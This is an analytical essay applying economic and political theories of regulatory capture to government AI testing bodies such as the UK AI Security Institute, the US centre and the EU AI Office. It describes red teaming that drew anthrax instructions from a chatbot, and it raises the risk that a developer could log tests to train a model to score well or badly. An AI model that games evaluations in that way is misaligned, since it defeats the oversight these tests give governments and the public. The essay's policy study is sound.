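# Theories of Regulatory Capture Applied to Government AI Testing Bodies

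## Government AI testing bodies and what they need from developers

Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it is meant to restrain. Most writing on the subject concerns agencies that grant licences, set prices or enforce standards. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually with no power to give the companies orders. Theories about rule-making agencies may not apply to bodies that only run tests, and much depends on how the testing is done.

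The developers are the companies that build these "frontier" models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their models for the British government, which launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart, called "the US centre" here, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice; since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers that AISI and the US centre lack.

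### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British procedure in some detail. The institute wrote it after roughly a year of testing and called parts of the procedure a pilot, so some specifics will have changed.

AISI and the US centre need developers' agreement to test unreleased models, because neither has a legal right to see them. AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, its parent department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists voluntary agreements between the US centre and Anthropic and OpenAI, joined in May 2026 by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI can't test every model, so it selected models by estimated risk, using the computing power that went into training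 as a rough proxy (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

AISI writes its tests before it gets access to a model, because the developer may by then be only days from release. Reviewers also approve the experiments and a draft of the report in advance. AISI compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's method before seeing the data. The draft covers the scoring rules and the kind of headline claim to expect, but the final prompts are not fixed because they depend on the model. AISI's stated reason for the practice is quality control under time pressure. It also matters for capture, because a method is harder to soften after the scores are in if reviewers have already approved it. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the method was not softened, because the methods are confidential.

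An ordinary user's account does not give government testers enough access to a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the public will get. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on examples the testers choose. Testers need this access because when a model refuses to help with a pathogen, they learn something about the refusal but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. AISI also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators, including the results of their internal tests, which it uses for calibration.

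AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A company that kept the questions could, in principle, train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if that suited the company.

The tests cover four areas: misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, a model's ability to act autonomously, and the strength of its safeguards. The cheapest method is to ask the model a set of questions and have a second AI model mark the answers against a rubric written by human experts. To test autonomous work, AISI gives the model software tools and sets it long tasks, often "capture the flag" exercises in which it must find a hidden string in a target computer system. Human experts also attack the model directly, which is known as red teaming. The most expensive method is an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the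 model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

AISI does not run all of this on every model. It arranged its tests in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2 | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
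| 3 | Full expert red teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

This triage is sensible, but if the quick tests miss something, nobody orders the slow ones. AISI listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question. The testing window also matters, because a developer that hands over a model ten days before launch has more or less ruled out the third tier, whatever its intentions. AISI has considered getting round this by doing most of the work on an earlier, similar "proxy" model.

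Even a long test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might. A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a test that finds none.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes how AISI's red team tested a chatbot's safeguards by sending it thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After testing, the team shares its results with the company. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the company then tries to fix the problem and reports back.

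AISI aims to get that report to the developer before release. It also passes what it learns to the rest of government, including the national security agencies. It does not approve systems. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute said that its goal was not to label any system "safe", that its feedback came with no warranty, and that release decisions belonged to the companies.

The public does not always learn what government testers find. AISI's policy in 2024 was to publish a selection of results and hold back proprietary, sensitive and security-related material. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced the model. By contrast, techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how AISI's first trends report aggregated results from two years of work on more than 30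 models. Developers also publish some findings in their own documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any found by the US centre, which stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 on the administration's instructions.

AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. So if AISI says nothing about a model, outsiders have no good way to tell whether its testers found no problems, found a problem that was then fixed, or never got access to the model.

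### A tester is not a regulator

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) has always presented itself as a testing body that gathers information, not as a regulator that can require a company to do something and punish it for refusing. In 2024, it wrote that it "is not a regulator" and called its work a secondary check.

British ministers answered parliamentary questions about giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) statutory powers in July 2025 and binding regulatory functions that October. Their written answers, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) and a second page of the same title, commit to neither, and both say that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new regulatory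 power and no obligation on developers in the accompanying plans, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

The American position is similar. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre, as Transformer puts it, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. The government can still coerce developers with little involvement from the centre. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but the centre, which is part of that department and seems to have tested the technology days earlier, had only a peripheral role in the decision.

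Access by agreement can also stop. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI acknowledged in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By mid-October, Narayan had announced that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

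The European Union, by contrast, places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models and fine their providers. The AI Office carries out these tasks on the Commission's behalf. Article 92 allows an evaluation when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for refusing access for an evaluation.

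So a developer can refuse AISI without penalty, while refusing the Commission may cost it a great deal of money. This difference is the main reason to include the EU as a contrast, though the Commission has had little time to use these powers.

### Budgets and staff

Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times that of the US centre, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at about eight times.

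The two outlets probably report different ratios of British to American funding because only one counts a loan. AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million), according to the column in Mint. The US centre has a $10 million appropriation for 2026 and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Including half the loan brings the American figure to $15 million and the ratio to just under six. Without the loan, the ratio is between eight and nine. Neither outlet shows its calculation, but these figures are consistent with both ratios.

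The gap may well grow. The British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million.

DSIT says AISI has over 100 technical employees. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which suggests the US centre has a few dozen people at most.

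| | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | 2024 |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers |
| Budget | About £66m a year; £240m award in 2025 | $10m for 2026, plus about $5m from a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (2025–26) | Less than a third of AISI's workforce, all roles | No comparable figure |
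| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act, Article 92 |

### Three dependencies

Taxpayers fund AISI and the US centre, which removes the familiar worry that a testing body will depend on developers for money. But both bodies still need things from developers that public funding can't easily buy.

Testing bodies most obviously need access to developers' models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that developers greatly respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". This was probably fair praise for AISI's competence, but it also means that AISI's ability to do its job depends partly on the good opinion of the companies whose products it tests.

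The second need is expertise. Few people know how to get the most out of a frontier model, and a large share of them work for the companies that build these models. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. AISI has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many recruits took a pay cut. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. During a test, the developer's own evaluators provide more expertise through the technical discussions AISI requests.

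Developers also help to frame risk, though this is less visible. Testers mostly find what they look for, so someone has to decide which harms to test for and how bad a score must be to cause concern. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) set its first priorities "based on engagement across industry and academia", and later wrote that it needed a framework for risk thresholds that it would share with the companies. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons that AISI's pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Perhaps that was never AISI's job, because image abuse was at most a marginal item on a list of priorities headed by weapons and cyberattacks. But AISI chose those priorities, and developers were among the people it consulted.

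## Stigler's theory that industry acquires its regulation

Testing bodies want access, expertise and a workable sense of risk from developers, but the best-known economic account of capture starts with what companies want from the state. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler claimed that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article has come to stand for the idea of regulatory capture, though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

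Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply and industries buy. The state can coerce people and firms, which even the largest company cannot do. It can tax them and tell them what to do without their consent. An industry that gets to use this power can make more money than it would by competing. Some rules plainly hurt the industry they cover (Stigler mentions heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards), but he thought these were exceptions that the same theory could explain.

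Stigler listed four benefits that an industry might seek from the state. The most obvious is a subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. An industry may also want control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Third, an industry may seek power over substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine, and airlines lobby for subsidised airports. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices, because firms that have shut out newcomers can still undercut each other.

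Stigler asked why the oil industry had chosen import quotas over a cash subsidy, which looks like the simplest benefit to ask for. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the industry to collect it. From this he hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

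These benefits come with drawbacks for the industry. Public procedures are slow and expensive, and they give outsiders a say. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the government's oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. This example doesn't fit the usual application of Stigler to AI, which treats regulation as a tool of the biggest companies.

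### Why five firms can beat 100 million people

Stigler argued that a rule often survives even when it costs the public more than it brings the industry, because a compact group of producers organises more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers. His explanation draws on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, as ProMarket (2021) notes.

Suppose a rule brings five firms $50 million each and costs 100 million people $5 each. The firms gain $250 million and the public loses $500 million, so the country is $250 million worse off. Now suppose that opposing the rule costs each person $10 in time and trouble. Nobody will do it, because even certain victory would save them only $5. A campaign group could fight the rule for far less per person. If everyone gave 10 cents, for example, it would have $10 million. But people who gave nothing would benefit just as much if the campaign won,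 so most would keep their 10 cents. The firms have the same free-rider problem in a much milder form. If lobbying for the rule costs $40 million, any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid the full amount itself.

Elections do little to correct this. People vote rarely, and they vote on everything at once, so a voter has almost no reason to study oil quotas. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can provide both by campaigning among its members, donating, raising funds and employing party workers. A politician who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and most of the people he saved a few dollars each will not notice. Stigler guessed that so many politicians were lawyers because companies could reward them by giving work to their law firms, whereas a doctor would have to be bribed.

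Frontier AI fits the demand side of this account fairly well. A few developers have very large stakes, and Stigler thought it plausible that a more concentrated industry could put more into lobbying. The account of the public fits less well, because some of the harms that testers look for would be much greater than a loss of $5 per person. Someone who believes that a model might help someone make a pathogen has a strong reason to object, but still has very little individual influence.

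### Truck weights and licensed trades

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. He expected higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks and in states with good roads, which heavy trucks would damage less. He also expected higher limits where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances and the railways there would object less.

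The results mostly supported Stigler's theory. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states, and an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Stigler called all three statistically significant, but his own figures for six-wheel trucks give road quality a t-value of 1.15, well below the usual threshold of about 2. A regulator serving the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the road-quality test can't distinguish his theory from the view that regulation serves the public. His most telling evidence is anecdotal and hard to explain as an effort to protect roads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations,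 but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Stigler's second test used the year in which each state first regulated entry to 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers. Large occupations should have won licences earlier because they had more votes, and those concentrated in big cities because they could organise more easily. He counted nine of the 22 estimated effects as significant, all in the expected direction, but admitted that the results were "not robust". The two factors explained a third of the variation in dates for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers.

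Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. It seems that organised customers can delay an industry's efforts to get regulation. Stigler also found that licensed professions earned more on average than unlicensed ones, $8,741 a year against $5,768. The licences themselves may explain this gap, since he assumed but did not show that it existed before licensing.

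Stigler's evidence was therefore thin for a claim that began "as a rule". Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but still saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Later events also counted against the theory. Congress opened the airlines to new entrants in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1980, over the truckers' opposition. Both industries were among Stigler's own examples, and the 1971 form of the theory does not obviously explain why such well-organised industries lost.

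### Peltzman's regulator has two constituencies

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, loosened the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support and can get it from both sides. Support, M, rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as the price, p, goes up. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). The regulator raises the price until the support that the next small increase would lose among consumers equals the support it would gain from the industry:

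−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × f′(p)

Suppose competition would bring the price to $10 and a monopolist would charge $20. Near $10, a small increase brings the industry a good deal of profit and loses the regulator few votes. Near $20, another few cents add almost nothing to profit but still annoy customers, so the regulator keeps the price below $20. The regulated price therefore ends up between the two, and an industry almost never gets everything it wants. The exact price depends on how well the industry and its customers can each organise.

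This theory is better than Stigler's because it leaves room for industries to lose, but its predictions are vaguer. Applied to AI testing, it suggests that politicians lose more support for being lenient towards developers when the public is paying attention. A politician would lose very little support by quietly shortening a test, but a lot by dropping tests altogether after a widely reported attack.

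### The price of silence

Stigler assumed that voters know little about regulation, but neither he nor Peltzman modelled an agency that knows more about a company than the legislature does. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a regulator that interest groups can pay to withhold what it knows from the legislature, which brings the theory much closer to the work of a testing body.

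The model has a company, an agency that inspects it and a Congress that relies on the agency's reports. The company knows whether its technology makes its costs low or high. Congress pays the company to produce, and would pay it less if it knew the company's costs were low. The agency discovers the truth with some fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide evidence by claiming to have found none.

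Here the damaging discovery is that the company has low costs. If Congress never hears of it, the company can pass as a high-cost producer and collect the same payment for less effort. Its gain is

G = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the cost-cutting effort that Congress expects of a high-cost company, ψ is what such effort costs the managers, and Δβ is the company's hidden cost advantage. The working-paper version, by Laffont and Tirole (1988), gives the condition for preventing a bribe. Turned round, it says that the company will buy silence when

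G > (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀)

The agency earns s₁ if it reports the discovery and s₀ if it reports nothing, so it loses s₁ − s₀ by staying silent. A benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the company $(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste in paying covertly. Suppose that silence is worth $50 million to the company, that λ is 1, and that the agency would lose $20 million by staying silent. The company must spend $40 million to make up that loss, so it pays. If Congress raises the reward for reporting so that the agency would lose $25 million or more, the bribe would cost at least $50 million and the company would no longer gain from it.

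Few of these rewards would look like bribes. Laffont and Tirole thought cash was uncommon and future jobs were more common. They also mention personal relationships, political donations, and an industry not criticising the agency in public.

In their model, Congress anticipates this. It rewards the agency just enough to keep it honest, and it demands less cost-cutting from high-cost companies, which lowers G and makes capture less rewarding. No bribes are paid, but incentives are weaker, prices are higher, and the low-cost company ends up with less than it would have had under an incorruptible agency. A record free of bribery therefore doesn't show that the threat of capture did no harm.

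Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the company to produce less because production pollutes. In the model, a badly informed Congress orders less output, so the environmentalists also gain when the agency hides certain findings. Oddly, making them more powerful raises the company's profit, provided that Congress can't shut the company down. Consumers who want the truth to come out have no influence, because hiding information is the only service the agency can sell. The model is artificial, and Laffont and Tirole called their assumption of a benevolent Congress "clearly an oversimplification", but it shows that a second lobby may not balance the first.

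AISI resembles this agency in that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a report that testers found nothing is always believable. For a developer, G is the loss from an adverse finding, such as a delayed launch, an expensive repair or bad headlines. The other side of the inequality is what the testers would lose by keeping quiet. If they gained nothing from reporting a flaw, even a small favour would be enough to silence them. But AISI's reputation rests on finding flaws that others miss, so a developer would probably have to offer a fairly large one.

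The comparison is harder to make when it comes to who lacks information, because ministers can see far more of AISI's findings than the public does. A developer that wanted to hide a finding from ministers would have to corrupt the institute's internal reporting, but one that only wanted to avoid headlines may get much of the secrecy it wants without doing anything, because of a confidentiality policy that also has sound security reasons behind it.

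### What a body without powers has to offer

Stigler argued that industries try to capture agencies that can benefit them. The table compares the four benefits he identified with the powers of the three bodies.

| Benefit | Stigler's example | AISI and the US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Air mail payments to airlines | Free expert testing | Little |
| Control of entry | No new trunk airlines after 1938 | None | No licences, but legal duties and a power to take models off the market |
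| Power over substitutes | Butter against margarine | At most, a critical report on a rival's model | A say in which models carry the heavier duties |
| Price-fixing | A ban on interest on current accounts | None | None |

AISI's testing gives developers a subsidy that is easy to overlook. When its red team finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards, the developer learns of a flaw that it might otherwise have paid outside specialists to find. Frontier companies get most of this help because AISI chooses models partly by how much computing power went into them, and they don't have to share it with many newcomers. The public also benefits if the company fixes the flaw.

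A favourable verdict would be worth more to a developer, but AISI declines to certify models as safe. A developer can still tell customers that government experts examined its model, and some will take that as an endorsement. The value of that endorsement depends on AISI's reputation for being hard to satisfy. If a testing body regularly sold favourable verdicts, they would soon become worthless, though that might not stop it from doing one important favour.

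Association with a testing body has commercial value even for companies that don't build frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes the British and American institutes for setting numerous validation standards with industry players, or letting those players set them. One such player is Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to developers. Scale announced its partnership with the US centre in a post in February 2025. The post suggests that the company thought the connection worth advertising, though it doesn't show that Scale had any improper influence.

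Developers are less likely to gain protection from lawsuits. Neither AISI nor the US centre can grant immunity. A developer might argue in court that it took reasonable care by submitting its model to government testers and fixing the problems they found, but the other side could easily respond by citing AISI's disclaimers.

Protection from stricter laws could be worth far more to developers, and all of them would benefit from it. A minister who can point to a respected institute that already tests the leading models has an answer for anyone who wants binding rules. Stigler's theory could explain why British ministers have been reluctant to give AISI new powers, but so could their own explanation, that existing regulators should do most of the overseeing. Under Stigler's theory, ministers and legislators would be the ones selling protection, and the testers would give them an excuse for it,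 perhaps without wanting to.

A company can't use AISI to delay a rival, because AISI can't hold up a release. The American government can, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed, but the US centre was peripheral to that decision. A company that wanted to obstruct a competitor would do better to lobby the department or the White House. This would change if a government required models to pass a test before they could be released or used in public contracts. The testing body would then control something like the airline licences of 1938.

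The EU AI Office already has much more to offer. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although providers don't need a licence or approval from the Office to launch one. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models to that group. Providers of these models have heavier duties, so a company near the threshold has an interest in how officials count operations.

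Developers also have more to gain from leniency in Brussels. A provider with an annual turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, G is very large for any finding that might lead to the maximum fine, whereas a finding by AISI leads to repairs and embarrassment. On the economic theory, the body with enforcement powers is therefore the more attractive target. People who want to protect AISI from industry by turning it into a regulator have to take this into account, even if the new powers would also make it less dependent on developers' goodwill.

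### Will safety rules keep competitors out?

Critics of AI regulation worry most about Stigler's second benefit, control of entry. Thomas Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. His definition covers both companies that get weak rules and companies that get strict rules aimed at their rivals. Free-market writers tend to stress the strict rules.

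The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in an old parable about regulation. Baptists want the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers want the same ban because it removes their competition. The Baptists' sincere support makes the law respectable, and the bootleggers profit from it. R Street also cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. Such public worry makes it easier for the bootleggers to hide their motives, but on Peltzman's account it also makes it riskier for a politician to give them a rule that does nothing for safety.

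Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it burdens small firms more. If safety testing and paperwork cost a hypothetical $20 million, they would add 2% to the budget of a $1 billion training run and 40% to that of a $50 million one. There are precedents in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's more recent view that large, established drug companies handle the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank reforms, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit.

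But the effect doesn't always run that way. A 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation* observed that small plants might gain from environmental rules if inspectors visited them less often and looked less closely. AI rules can build in a similar exemption. The EU's computing threshold spares a small company that trains a modest model from the heaviest duties. The burden falls on a challenger about to cross the threshold, but such a company can already afford an extremely expensive training run, so the cost of the tests may be a minor obstacle next to the cost of chips.

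Voluntary testing by AISI is an even weaker barrier to entry. Taxpayers fund it, a newcomer can launch without it, and the burden falls on established developers, who give up staff time and days before a release. The entry-barrier argument has real force against a licensing system for frontier models and some force against mandatory tests with high fixed costs, but it is weak against the testing bodies that Britain and the United States have now.

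Developers' aims are also somewhat uncertain. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none. A company can seek entry barriers and weak rules at different times, asking for a licence that its rivals can't get and for gentle treatment once it has one. But anyone who warns of capture should say which of these they mean, because the remedies differ. Fewer rules would address an entry barrier but not rules that are already too weak.

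### Every policy has winners

The economist Roger Noll raised an objection that applies to all of this. Every policy leaves somebody better off, so if an investigator looks for the winners afterward and concludes that they acquired the policy, the theory can't be proven wrong and explains very little.

In AI testing, opposite decisions can each benefit some developers. If AISI publishes a damaging report on one developer, its rivals gain, and if AISI withholds the report, that developer gains. Mandatory testing might protect incumbents from newcomers, while having no testing would save them money. An analyst could describe any of these four outcomes as capture by industry, so none of them is good evidence of it.

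An industry can gain from a rule that does what the public wanted. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled the relation between companies that build base models and companies that adapt them for particular uses. In their model, badly designed minimum standards lowered overall safety because the base-model companies relied on the duties of those downstream and did less themselves. Better-designed rules improved safety and left both kinds of company better off. The result is theoretical, but it shows that a rule's benefit to firms doesn't prove they captured the regulator. Peltzman's point about medicines supports the same conclusion, since a safety rule can favour large firms and still be worth having.

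The same caution applies to counts of industry influence. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted 100 articles by 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases. The articles came from the periods around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when lobbying and news coverage of it were both likely to be heavy. The count is decent evidence that companies were trying to shape policy in many ways, but it does not establish how often they succeeded or what the governments would have done otherwise.

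Noll's objection applies only partly to Stigler. Besides noting that railways had benefited from truck regulation, he worked out which states should have had stricter limits if the railways had influence, and the data could have proved him wrong. A comparable test for AISI might be whether, among flaws of similar severity, it is less likely to publish a serious finding when the developer has more money at stake in the launch. After testing more than 30 models, AISI may well have enough records to attempt this. Outsiders don't, because its trends report pools the results and AISI chooses what else to publish.

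## Carpenter and Moss on degrees of capture and how to prove it

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss share Noll's worry about investigators who look for whoever benefited from a regulation and then declare the regulator captured. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They accept that capture happens, but they think that it comes in degrees, that most critics offer too little evidence for it, and that a regulator under some industry influence may still do the public a lot of good.

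### Why capture is over-diagnosed

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss found many of these claims plausible but thought few had solid evidence. They compared the problem to a murder inquiry. If neighbours saw a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father's murder, detectives would have good reason to question the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence alone.

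Scholars have made the same mistake with an 1892 letter, which they have repeatedly quoted as evidence that industry captured even the earliest national regulators. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had put the railways under a federal commission. Olney thought the commission could be useful to the railways because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to adopt the railways' view.

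More recent work often infers capture from who benefits. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that they now liked the rule because it would be expensive for newcomers. He may be right, but he did not rule out that the rule survived because American law is hard to change or because the public supported it.

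Some well-known cases of capture look weaker after a closer reading of the records. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked this account, and Philip Wallach of the Brookings Institution summarizes their findings in his review *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters disagreed with one another, and some of them supported expansion more strongly than anyone else. In the volume's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call the evidence of capture in this case "essentially zero".

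The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon spill, is a harder case because some of its officials did take bribes and excessive gifts. But Christopher Carrigan found that the agency's preference for energy production had broad public support, and that elected legislators had given it aims that were hard to reconcile. The officials' corruption therefore does not by itself prove that the industry changed the agency's policy.

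A false diagnosis matters because it tends to lead to the wrong remedy. Anyone who believes, as Stigler's followers do, that industry captures regulators more or less completely will naturally want to abolish the regulation. If the capture is only partial, abolition may leave the public worse off.

### What the definition demands

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favour isn't enough, though nobody has settled how many would be. The definition covers both making and applying laws, and it does not specify how the industry must exert its influence, which could be through campaign donations, threats or the promise of jobs.

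The public interest is the most contentious term. Some would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by adding up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures but ask for a "defeasible" account, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. This rules out defining the public interest as whatever the industry dislikes.

Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using the intent of a statute as the benchmark. An analyst can do this for the EU AI Office, which has the AI Act, but has to propose a benchmark for AISI and the US centre, which have no such statute. One candidate is that a testing body serves the public when it finds dangerous capabilities before release and tells someone who can act on them. Carpenter and Moss would want this benchmark to be open to dispute, and people could reasonably disagree with it, for instance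 over how much the public itself should learn.

The word "intent" refers to the industry's intent. Officials may believe they are doing the right thing, but firms must actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. Showing that firms benefit isn't enough, because the benefit can also come from coincidence, a regulator's mistake or the side effects of a good rule. AI developers have an obvious motive to want gentle tests, but under this definition that motive doesn't prove that capture shaped the tests they get.

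Carpenter and Moss call "regulated industry" in their definition of capture a convenient shorthand, because trade unions or activists could also bend a regulator to their own ends. They mention groups that value safety more than the general public does. A critic who thinks that AI safety campaigners have too much influence over AISI could therefore claim capture, but would have to meet the same standard of proof as someone who alleges capture by developers. AISI does not regulate anyone, so the definition fits it only if "regulation" includes government testing and how officials use the results.

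### Proving a case

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for diagnosing capture. The analyst must offer a defeasible model of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose that AISI stopped testing whether models can manipulate people, and a researcher suspected that developers were behind it. She would have to explain why the public was better off with those tests, and answer the objection that the same staff could do more good by testing for cyberattacks. She would need AISI's earlier plans to show that something had changed, and evidence that developers wanted the tests dropped and acted on it. An email asking AISI to drop them would help a great deal, unless AISI had already decided to do so because the results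 were uninformative, in which case the developers' attempt to influence the decision made no difference.

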